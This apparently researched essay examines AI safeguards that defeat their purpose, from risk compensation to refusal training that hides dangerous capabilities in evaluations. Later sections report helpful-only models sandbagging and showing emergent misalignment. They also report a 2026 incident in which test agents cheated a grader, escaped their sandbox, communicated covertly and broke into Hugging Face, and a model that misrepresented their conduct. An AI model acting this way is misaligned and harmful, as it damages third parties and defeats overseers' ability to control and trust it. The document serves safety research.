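# When AI safety measures cause the harm they are meant to prevent

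## What it means for a safeguard to defeat its purpose

An AI safeguard is any measure adopted to reduce a stated harm from AI systems. For example, developers train models to decline dangerous requests and test the models before release. Governments write liability laws and reporting rules, and companies decide who may inspect their work. Most of these measures probably do some good, with some drawbacks. But sometimes a safeguard increases the harm it targets, or hides that harm from the people responsible for dealing with it. Doctors, economists and sociologists knew about this pattern well before anyone looked for it in AI.

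A road safety campaign in Texas is a simple example. From August 2012, the state's electronic roadside signs showed, for one week each month, how many people had died on its roads so far that year. Officials hoped this would make drivers more careful. Hall and Madsen (2022), in *Roadside safety messages increase crashes by distracting drivers*, compared those weeks with the other weeks of the same month on the same stretches of road. They found two to three per cent more crashes in the ten kilometres after each sign when the number was displayed. They argue that the number makes drivers anxious and takes their attention off the road.

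### Five outcomes that people confuse

The Texas signs are an example of a reversal, where the targeted harm is greater with the safeguard than it would have been without it. People who say a measure "backfired" often mean something weaker, and a hypothetical example helps distinguish the possibilities. Suppose 100 AI incidents would occur next year without a certain rule, and 60 would occur with it if everyone kept behaving as before.

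| Outcome | Incidents that occur | Incidents on record | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 100 | 100 | The rule never had any force |
| Side effect | 60 | 60 | The rule works, but some other harm grows |
| Partial offset | 80 | 80 | People or models react, and half the benefit is lost |
| False assurance | 100 | 60 | The rule changed what gets measured and left the danger in place |
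| Reversal | 110 | 110 | There is more of the targeted harm than with no rule at all |

An offset is the part of a rule's expected benefit that is lost because people or models change their behaviour in response. Suppose a rule would cut incidents from 100 to 60 if nobody reacted. As a share of the expected benefit, the offset is then (incidents that occur − 60) ÷ 40, which gives 50% at 80 incidents and 125% at 110. At exactly 100, the whole benefit is gone, and the result looks the same as if the rule had never done anything. A useless rule should go, but a rule that people have cancelled out may only need better incentives around it.

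The number of incidents that would have happened without a safeguard can only be estimated, and last year's total is a poor substitute for that estimate. If AI use is growing fast, incidents could climb from 100 to 110 after a new rule when they would have reached 130 without it, so the rule has prevented 20. A rule can also add incidents while the total falls. If incidents drop from 100 to 90 but would have dropped to 80 without the rule, it has caused 10.

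A safeguard can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent without anyone changing their behaviour in response. In 1987 researchers began a randomised trial of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats in people who had recently had a heart attack, to learn whether fewer such beats would mean fewer sudden deaths. The drugs suppressed the beats. But by 1989, as *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts, more patients were dying on two of them than on placebo, and doctors stopped giving those two. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* reports that deaths from disturbed heart rhythm, which the treatment was meant to prevent, rose along with deaths overall. The drugs themselves caused the additional deaths, even though they reduced the irregular beats that doctors could easily monitor.

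False assurance and reversal can occur together, and false assurance can also cause reversal. If a developer releases a model because a test was reassuring, and would have held it back without the test, the harm that follows is attributable to the safeguard. Reversal depends on what people do with the result, so a misleading test that nobody acts on is only false assurance.

This section considers one safeguard and one harm at a time. The broader argument that AI safety work as a whole does net harm requires a different kind of evidence.

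### Where the idea comes from

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton published *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, an essay on why deliberate actions often have results that nobody planned. The causes Merton identified included ignorance and the assumption that what worked before will work again. Another was the "imperious immediacy of interest", where people want the first result so badly that they don't consider the later ones. People can also overlook later results because their basic values seem to require the action. Merton noted that a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes. For example, Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers encouraged them to organise, which slowed the process Marx had foreseen. Merton added that unforeseen results are not necessarily bad.

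The economist Sam Peltzman tested whether US car safety rules had defeated their purpose. The rules, which date from 1966, required carmakers to fit seat belts and other safety devices. A driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to avoid one, an argument that *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment* (Keeler, 1993) traces to a 1970 work by Lester Lave and W. E. Weber. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices. In a 1975 article, Peltzman looked for this benefit in the death statistics and could not find it. Some car occupants survived who would otherwise have died, but more pedestrians died, and there were more non-fatal accidents. His companion study of the same year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, is more cautious and describes the evidence as broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking".

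Later estimates disagree about the size of the offset. Critics objected that Peltzman's aggregate death rates were the wrong measure, and that the benefit reappeared once they accounted for motorcycles. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated the model with richer data and found little or no offset. *Buckle-Up or Slow-Down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1992) found a substantial but imprecisely estimated offset, and concluded that mandatory restraints combined with looser speed limits would reduce deaths only modestly. In a later interview, Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" that a student would have to redo today, but defended the theory behind it. According to Peltzman, critics accept that people respond to safety measures but disagree about how much.

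Even Peltzman's 1975 figures, often cited as proof that safety rules backfire, describe an offset of about 100% and no more, meaning that the added deaths roughly cancelled out the lives saved. The figures do show why we have to specify which harm a rule is meant to prevent before counting it. If the rules aimed to reduce all road deaths, we have to subtract the extra pedestrian deaths from the number of occupants saved. If they aimed to protect people inside cars, the rules worked, and the pedestrian deaths are a substantial side effect.

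The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, Wilde (1982) argued that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk its members aim for. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) describes this target as the level people "accept, tolerate, prefer, desire or choose", given what they expect to gain and lose by behaving safely. In this theory, if a road is made safer, people drive faster until the danger returns to its previous level, so only a change in the target has a lasting effect. In the example, any rule that leaves the target unchanged ends up at 100.

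In *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety* (Wilde, Robertson and Pless), Wilde's evidence for the theory includes countries that switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. He argues that accidents fell at first because drivers overestimated the danger, but that the reduction was temporary. This fits the theory, but it also fits the idea that people take care when a situation is new to them. Accident figures can't settle the matter because, as Hoyes points out in *Risk homeostasis theory*, studies of losses before and after a change can never reveal whether individuals have a target level of risk. It is reasonable to expect some offset from a safety measure, but the claim that the offset must always be complete is much stronger, and the car-safety estimates don't support it.

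### Why "this will backfire" needs evidence

Readers should be suspicious of the claim that a reform will backfire, because opponents of reform have made it for two centuries. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, a lecture that grew into the 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1988) found it in arguments against the French Revolution, universal suffrage and the welfare state. The claim appeals to people who don't want to attack a popular goal directly, since they can endorse the goal and argue that the measure will achieve the opposite.

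Hirschman called this the perversity thesis and grouped it with two other stock objections, futility and jeopardy. As *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) restates them, a perverse proposal aggravates the problem it is meant to solve, a futile one has no effect on it, and one that creates jeopardy endangers some other value. The three leave out the partial offset, where a measure loses only some of its benefit, perhaps because it makes a poor slogan, yet Hirschman thought it the typical result. Seat belts may make some drivers less vigilant and so cause some accidents, but Hirschman considered it "quite unlikely" that fatal accidents would rise overall. Some kinds of help provoke hardly any reaction. For example, people do not injure themselves at work to qualify for disability payments.

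Falsely claiming that a safeguard backfires can also do damage. Critics of England's Poor Laws said that relief for the poor created poverty, and in 1834 Parliament replaced the more generous system with workhouses designed to deter people from applying. The results discredited the critics' argument for decades. In Colombia, Hirschman kept hearing that a 1936 land law meant to turn tenants into owners had only led landlords to evict them. When he went through the historical record, he found that the law had several useful achievements.

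In an essay for The American Prospect looking back on the book, Hirschman described a memorandum about a plan to collect child support directly from absent fathers' wages. The memorandum listed every bad reaction its writers could think of: fathers might press for abortions, take jobs off the books, or move to another state under a new name. Hirschman remarked that such a list "says, of course, very little about their likely incidence". He still wanted reformers to look for real dangers in their own proposals until further searching was no longer worth the effort.

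A reversal is shown when somebody has measured the targeted harm with and without the safeguard and has ruled out the obvious other causes of the difference. The heart-drug trial meets this standard because it assigned the drug at random. The Texas evidence comes close. Hall and Madsen found no increase in crashes on the road before each sign, and no excess in the same week of the month in the years before the messages began. A reversal is merely plausible when there is good evidence for the mechanism but nobody has measured whether the loss exceeds the benefit. Without such evidence, the claim is an allegation, as are most predictions by companies that a rule they dislike will make everyone less safe. The absence of a measured reversal also doesn't prove that a safeguard works.

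Hirschman was also optimistic because governments make policy in small repeated steps, which gives them a good chance of noticing a perverse effect and correcting it. This reason applies less well to AI, because it holds only while people can see the results. A safeguard that distorts test scores or discourages incident reports spoils the evidence needed to correct it.

### How a model is trained, tested and released

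A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The developer first trains it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge, including some that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer, and it has no settled habits about which requests to answer.

Further training gives it those habits. In fine-tuning, the developer supplies examples of good answers and adjusts the weights to make similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more common. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, can use either method. Many models also learn to write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers check this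 text, called the chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour.

Training reinforces whatever fits the examples or earns the score, which may differ from what the developer intended. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 970 examples of an assistant cheating on minor tasks. Each example included a standing instruction to care only about passing the grading script. When asked unrelated questions under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, about as often as before the training. When the researchers replaced four fifths of the bad examples with clean ones, the rate unexpectedly rose to 15.7%. The rate did not change under an ordinary instruction, so a tester who used only ordinary prompts would have missed the increase.

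Clarke and colleagues think the clean examples provided a contrast. When every example contains both the task and the odd instruction, the model can't separate the two from the data, and training tends to tie the bad behaviour to the task. Clean examples of the same task, without the instruction, shift the association onto the instruction. This is about as strong as evidence gets, because the researchers could train the same model with and without the clean data. However, it comes from one small model under laboratory conditions, and it reveals little about how often developers cause this kind of problem by accident. Evidence about laws and company rules is bound to be weaker, because nobody can repeat the same year with and without a liability law.

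Before release, developers test what a model can do and what it tends to do. A test of ability depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to get the model to show its full skill. A model that refuses a question about viruses may still know the answer, so testers sometimes use a helpful-only model, a version made to answer every request. Low scores can also come from sandbagging, when a model performs badly on purpose or a developer tests half-heartedly. Tests of tendency record how the model behaves in a sample of situations, and they miss whatever the sample leaves out. Some developers also invite outside evaluators, independent organisations that run their own tests or investigate after something has gone wrong.

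Most leading developers keep the weights on their own computers and let customers send requests, which allows them to add guardrails, meaning filters, warnings and checks that operate while the model is in use. Others publish the weights, so anyone can run the model without the guardrails or retrain it to drop its refusals. Customers increasingly run models as agents, which carry out long tasks by issuing commands, browsing the web and editing files. An agent's mistake can do damage before a person sees it. To learn from such mistakes, developers and regulators need someone to record them, and that person often works for the company that would have to pay for the damage.

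## Refusal training that makes dangerous capabilities look smaller in tests

Developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release, and refusal training can make those abilities look smaller than they are. In many of these tests, testers ask the model questions and count the correct answers. A refusal is scored the same as a wrong answer, so the score depends on both what the model knows and how willing it is to answer.

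### How refusals lower a score

If the model is equally likely to refuse easy and hard questions, then

measured score = (1 − refusal rate) × true accuracy

where true accuracy is the share of questions the model would get right if it answered them all. Suppose true accuracy is 70%, and the developer considers any model above 60% dangerous. The model refuses 40 questions out of 100 and gets 70% of the remaining 60 right, so it scores 42% and appears to be well below the threshold. In this example, a refusal rate of 15% would already be enough to hide the danger.

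Testers can correct for refusals in two ways, so the same 100 questions can produce three different scores:

| How testers treat a refusal | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As a wrong answer | 42 ÷ 100 | 42% |
| As if the question had not been in the test | 42 ÷ 60 | 70% |
| As a correct answer | (42 + 40) ÷ 100 | 82% |

Leaving refusals out gives the true 70% here only because we assumed that the refused questions are as hard as the rest. Models mostly refuse the questions that sound most dangerous, and those may well be harder. Counting every refusal as correct avoids this assumption and gives an upper limit, which will usually be too high.

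OpenAI publishes the upper limit, which counts refusals as correct, next to the raw score. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical knowledge involved in creating a biological threat, the kind people usually pick up by working in a laboratory. GPT-6 Astra's raw score was 63.33%, well under the 80% expert baseline that OpenAI uses as a threshold. With refusals counted as correct, it scored 90.00%. The difference implies that Astra refused about 27% of the questions, and leaving those out would give about 86%, so either correction puts the model above the threshold. OpenAI relied on the corrected figure and kept its stricter biological safeguards in place, so the low raw score did no harm in this case.

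The upper limit is also flawed, because it rises whenever refusals rise. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in Astra's adjusted scores mostly to safety training rather than new ability. So when a developer makes a model more cautious, the raw score understates its ability and the adjusted score overstates it, which makes both poor measures of progress from one model to the next.

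If a model refuses every request in a test, no correction to its score can show what it is able to do. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* from SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, includes a task in which a model has to design genetic sequences that get past the checks DNA suppliers run on their orders. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI intended to release refused the task, while the helpful-only version set the highest score SecureBio had seen. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant of that later model, with OpenAI's external filters switched off, rarely refused the same task. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. A tester who saw only the updated variant could not have told whether the model was able to do the task.

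Filters outside the model distort scores in the same way. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it screened prompts about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and either refused the flagged ones or passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The testing company Vals AI scored the system on a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 55.56% when those questions counted as failures, which moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The higher score includes Opus 4.8's answers, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the filters concealed, but 94th place clearly understates what Fable 5 can do.

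The same article argues that a score without the filters would also mislead, because it would describe a model the public can't use. I think that's true for a customer who wants to know what the product will do for them, but not for someone judging the worst case, who wants to know what the model could do if the safeguards failed or somebody lifted them. Anthropic had already lifted them for a few trusted partners, who received the same model under the name Claude Mythos 5.

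### What the refusals leave in place

Low scores caused by refusals are a problem partly because refusals can be bypassed or removed. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) list several ways this happens in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. Users trick hosted models into answering, customers misuse services that let them retrain a model, and thieves or insiders could take the weights. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can try to remove the refusals, and the developer can't take the model back.

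The same group measured how much ability refusals conceal. For *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, studied ten open models from two families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion weights. They tested ability and willingness separately:

- For ability, they used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions relate to weapons and attacks but are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The researchers also took whichever of the four options the model rated most probable, which gives an answer even when the model is about to refuse.
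- For willingness, they used a language model to generate 1,111 openly dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

They ran both tests on the original models and on versions whose refusals they had removed. They multiplied accuracy by compliance to get what they call effective dangerous capability. This is the same formula as in the exam example, since the compliance rate is one minus the refusal rate.

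In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the refusals hardly changed it. Compliance changed enormously. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%. Applying those two rates to the smallest and largest models gives a rough picture of the result:

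| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 85% |
| Product at 5% compliance | 3% | 4% |
| Product at 95% compliance | 52% | 81% |

Actual compliance varied between models, and one Llama model with 70 billion weights complied much more often than the others even with its safeguards intact. But the overall pattern matches what Dombrowski and colleagues measured. Effective dangerous capability stayed roughly constant as models grew when safeguards were in place, but rose with model size when they were removed. Someone who tested only the original models would have had little reason to worry more about the largest one, even though those tests understated its dangerous capability the most.

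The product is a crude measure. Answering harmless multiple-choice questions is much easier than guiding someone through an attack, and if models are worse at openly dangerous questions than at harmless ones, the figures exaggerate the danger. Some of the altered models also scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower on ordinary trivia questions, and both model families had only the basic safety training common at the time. I still find the main result convincing, because the models went from complying with almost no requests to complying with almost all of them, while their accuracy barely changed. That would be hard to explain if the original training had removed much of their knowledge.

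### Publishing results before and after safeguards

Noticing this problem requires test results from both before and after safeguards are added, but in early 2025 most developers did not publish both. Bowen and colleagues reviewed what the leading companies disclosed. OpenAI reported both sets of results for its o1 model. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its models but did not say how often those still refused, and it gave no results for the finished models. Google tested only the finished version of Gemini 1.5. Meta published a single sentence about Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek and Alibaba published little or nothing. Outside evaluators also mostly tested finished models, possibly because companies gave them no other versions.

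Their argument for publishing both is that the two results call for different decisions in combination:

| | The finished model refuses reliably | The finished model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ability without safeguards** | Probably safe to release, even with public weights | Possibly safe now, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| **Dangerous ability without safeguards** | Possibly safe as a hosted service, but not with public weights | Not safe to release in any form yet |

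A test of the finished model alone can't distinguish between the two cells on the left. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a shorter version of the argument, applied the scheme to four models of the time. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability with harmless chemistry questions. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70 to 75% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. When the researchers rewrote the questions as dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and the other three with fewer than 15%. So o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro looked similar on dangerous requests, although o1 was far better at chemistry. The researchers chose their danger thresholds (60% accuracy and 20% compliance) only as illustrations, so the results don't establish how dangerous any of the models was.

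Reporting has improved since then, at least at two of the companies. The GPT-6 Astra card gives raw and adjusted scores for tests of whether a model could help novices with known biological threats. For harder tests, of whether it could help experts create new threats, OpenAI also reports results from a helpful-only version. For some risks, Anthropic now reports results from both the helpful-only version and the finished model. In a test of running online influence campaigns, the finished version of Claude Opus 5 refused, and the helpful-only version remained well below the ability needed to run a campaign autonomously. The refusal alone would not have shown that the model lacked this ability. Anthropic also ran this test on a helpful-only version of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

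It is therefore well established that refusal training distorts test scores, and a developer who relies on raw scores gets false assurance. This becomes a reversal only if a lowered score also leads to a release that does more harm than the refusals prevent, and I know of no documented case. The nearest candidate may be Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta published after finding no "meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". As Bowen and colleagues point out, Meta didn't specify whether the version it tested still refused harmful requests. But nobody has shown that a different test would have changed Meta's decision, or that harm followed. For now a reversal is plausible, and somewhat more so if a developer has its own reasons not to test thoroughly.

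### Helpful-only models have defects of their own

The obvious remedy is to test a helpful-only version of the model. Developers can make one by leaving refusals out of training or by training the finished model to comply with every request. Testers then treat this version as the same model without the refusals.

Some early evidence supported this. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which never had refusal training, gave bad answers 7% of the time on a set of questions about values and conduct, but only in a few narrow ways, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user.

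In 2026, researchers with access to Anthropic's internal models examined the assumption more thoroughly and found it often fails. They tested helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with two altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, one called Jinx. The tests included harmful requests, open-ended questions about the model's wishes, conversations with a deluded user, and arithmetic problems where a good score would work against a goal in the model's instructions.

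Jinx behaved worst. Its outputs included suggestions that users commit crimes, wishes for world domination and, occasionally, made-up instructions to ignore human laws. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less often, and its bad outputs were mostly wishes for fewer restrictions so that it could help people better. This behaviour is an example of emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad example (here, compliance with harmful requests) produces bad behaviour more broadly. Four of the five models also went along with users' delusions, as if they had learned not to contradict users on any subject.

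Several other results bear directly on tests of ability:

- **Leftover refusals.** Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still refused harmful requests often, and Opus 4.5 did so to some extent. The refusal formula applies to such models just as it does to finished ones.
- **Sandbagging.** Helpful-only Opus 4.5 deliberately did badly at arithmetic much more often than the ordinary version when its instructions contained a conflicting goal. The ordinary version often recognised the set-up as a test and rejected it, while the helpful-only version put the goal ahead of accuracy. The other four sandbagged about as much as their ordinary counterparts, or less.
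- **Compliance without a candid answer.** On topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive, ordinary Qwen3.5 either refused or gave the government's view 93.5% of the time, and the government's view made up 72.5 points of that. The version without refusals gave the government's view 96.5% of the time.

Removing Qwen's refusals made it answer, but the answers were mostly propaganda. A tester who did the same with a weapons question could easily mistake a poor answer for the best one the model can give.

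To find the cause, the researchers trained their own helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models on examples of compliance with harmful requests and some maths problems. Many of the same defects appeared, and misalignment generally grew as training went on. When the researchers replaced the compliance examples with the same amount of harmless data, they saw no egregious misalignment, so the anti-refusal training was responsible, at least in these models.

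They also partly fixed the problem by writing a description of the character a helpful-only model should have and training models on questions and answers about it. These models were less misaligned and more consistent, although they still often endorsed delusions. Some versions were also trained on invented documents describing the character, and those versions sandbagged more than ordinary models. Occasionally they sandbagged even when their instructions contained no conflicting goal, after making one up.

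A helpful-only version is poor evidence of how a released model tends to behave, since the training that removed its refusals may have changed its other behaviour. For tests of ability, I think sandbagging is a real but unproven concern. It appeared in arithmetic problems designed to elicit it, and nobody has shown that it lowered a published score on weapons or hacking.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra offer limited evidence on whether refusal training lowers test scores. On three new tests of advanced biological prediction, the helpful-only version did slightly better than the released model on two and slightly worse on the third, and every score was below OpenAI's thresholds. Testing both versions and using the better score, as OpenAI did on the third test, is a sensible precaution. But running capable models with fewer safeguards has its own dangers, as OpenAI learned in July 2026 when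 agents in a hacking test attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

### When a low score is evidence of inability

A high score is enough to show that a model has an ability, but testers who want to conclude from a low score that it lacks one must also argue that they got the model to do its best. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lays out what such an argument would have to include.

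The developer starts by listing the ways the model might underperform. It might sandbag, keep some aversion to harmful tasks despite helpful-only training, or imitate how a person would do the task when it has better methods available. The developer then has to argue that helpful-only training removes these habits. This is reasonable for a habit that appears across many tasks, because it will come up repeatedly during training. Redwood Research thinks aversion to harm is probably like this, so including some dangerous tasks in the training should remove it. (The leftover refusals in Sonnet 4.5 suggest that developers don't always manage this.) But a model that sandbags only on a few strategically important tasks could go through the same training unchanged.

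For those tasks, the developer can train the model on problems like the ones in the test, reward good performance, and see how far the score rises. This is stronger evidence, but it also relies on assumptions. The model has to underperform on the training problems as well as the test problems, or training has nothing to correct. If ten dangerous tasks are split evenly between training and testing, a model might hold back on just one, and that one might be in the test half. The grader also has to recognise when the model is holding back, which becomes difficult once the model is better at the task than the people judging it.

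When Redwood Research published this analysis, it thought models could not yet sandbag in such a targeted way, so prompting a helpful-only model would be enough. Developers can no longer assume that models lack this ability. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to sandbag on the same set of multiple-choice questions that Dombrowski and colleagues used, and the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. After testing several ways of detecting this, OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. Astra was following instructions, so the result shows that it can sandbag but is little evidence of whether it would choose to. Still, a developer who claims that a model lacks a capability now needs some other reason to believe the model was trying during the test.

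Even a good argument holds only for the conditions at the time of the test, because people keep finding ways to get more out of existing models. A developer that keeps the weights secure can repeat its tests as methods improve and restrict the model if the results get worse. Once it publishes the weights, it can still repeat the tests but can do little about the results.

### Removing the ability itself: Kimi K3.1 Pro

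The Chinese company Moonshot faced this problem in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes growing fears that more autonomous AI would make hacking worse. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training instead of relying on refusals. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

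Unlike a drop caused by refusals, the drop in this score reflects a real reduction in danger, because a model that has learned less about attacks has less to reveal when somebody removes its safeguards. Moonshot also published the score the model would have had without the safeguard, a comparison that most claims about safeguards lack.

The reduction was small, though. The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33% on the same test, so removing the material cancelled only about a sixth of the increase between the two models. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) notes that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the filtering probably limited what the later training added but left the base model's existing knowledge of hacking in place. People who download the weights can also train the model on attack material, and the 81% doesn't include any ability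 this might add.

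## The 2026 hacking test whose AI agents attacked Hugging Face

Testing a model with its safeguards lowered means running a more dangerous system than any customer gets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing this way for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

### What OpenAI was testing

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent is given a piece of software, told about a flaw in it, and asked to turn the flaw into a working attack. The agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. In July it launched tens of thousands of these agents at once, and many ran for several days.

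About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. This model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. OpenAI had reduced both models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks, though neither was a helpful-only model, and had switched off the filters that block such tasks for customers. It had also left out the standing instructions to stay within bounds that it gives its commercial models. Its chain-of-thought monitors covered much of its other work but not these tests.

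That left isolation as the main safeguard. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer with no direct internet access, and could install software only through a package service that OpenAI ran internally.

OpenAI already had reasons to doubt this arrangement. During training runs in May, agents had begun leaving one another messages in the package service and using it to reach the internet, and one internal team noticed. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run whose agents were misusing the service, but the people on call advised them that they didn't need to stop it. By early July agents had gained administrator control of the service and crashed it through heavy use. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the flaw it knew about, and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the response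 didn't yet understand the significance of the messages between agents.

### The attack and the two disclosures

By 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them. Over the next three days, agents combined these with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to get into its production systems. OpenAI counts 41 servers where they ran their own code. They also took more credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. A large share of the agents stopped abruptly early on 12 July, for reasons investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

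Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish. The company had reported it to law enforcement and did not know which model was responsible. It had found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

The disclosure also described a smaller problem with safeguards. Hugging Face's staff asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack logs, but the models' guardrails blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and ran it on their own computers. Guardrails meant to prevent hacking had therefore hindered the victim's investigation, while the attacking agents ran without guardrails. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

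OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had turned back to the company's internal systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster, a group of linked servers. An alert about unusual activity that day started the investigation that connected the two events. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible. It described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and thought they had gone to Hugging Face for the answers.

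### What METR found about the agents' motive

OpenAI then let METR, an outside evaluator, investigate. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, working from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

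It also gave a different explanation for the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate their flags without hacking anything, and they could have submitted them. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check their records and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They spent days looking for ways to fool that grader. They targeted Hugging Face because they thought it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could reveal how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

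To estimate how common this motive was, METR had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour:

| Motive | Agents that expressed it | Agents with this as their main motive |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding or reaching the scorer | 97 | About 60 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' records | 89 | About 30 |

The researchers had no time to check the classifications in detail, and they think the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might want another agent's records to copy its answer or to see how it was graded. In its August account, OpenAI still treats looking up solutions as a main motive. Both accounts describe the agents as trying to cheat on a test, and neither reports that they wanted to harm Hugging Face.

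Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but most took part anyway. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined in. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did so.

The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. METR caught the model making errors and describing malicious behaviour too charitably, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The percentages for motive are less reliable than the counts of agents and messages, which are probably sound.

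### Three possible causes

OpenAI lowered refusals on purpose for the test. METR thinks the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, although it did not investigate this. But the filters would also have blocked much of the test, because ExploitGym tests the kind of work they are meant to stop, and the resulting low score would have given false assurance.

OpenAI could have kept its standing instructions and monitoring without blocking the test in this way, and the evidence for keeping them is stronger. In an experiment after the incident, OpenAI found that attacks on outside infrastructure could become more than 100 times rarer when a model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. It also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. These figures may overstate how well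 the safeguards work, because OpenAI improved its monitors after it knew what to look for, and it describes the experiments with instructions as preliminary in its technical report. The case for using such instructions in tests also depends on whether they would lower scores on the intended tasks.

The evidence is very clear that weak isolation allowed the agents to reach Hugging Face. All the agents shared the same package service, and flaws in that service let them communicate and reach the internet. In a sealed sandbox, they would still have tried to cheat, but they could not have attacked Hugging Face.

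A second incident helps separate the effect of isolation from the effects of the other causes. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was running its own hacking tests that month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs across seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

| | OpenAI, 7–13 July | AISI, 25–28 July |
|---|---|---|
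| Filters against hacking | Off | Off |
| Internet access | Blocked until agents found a way around | Open by design |
| Escape from the sandbox | Yes | No |
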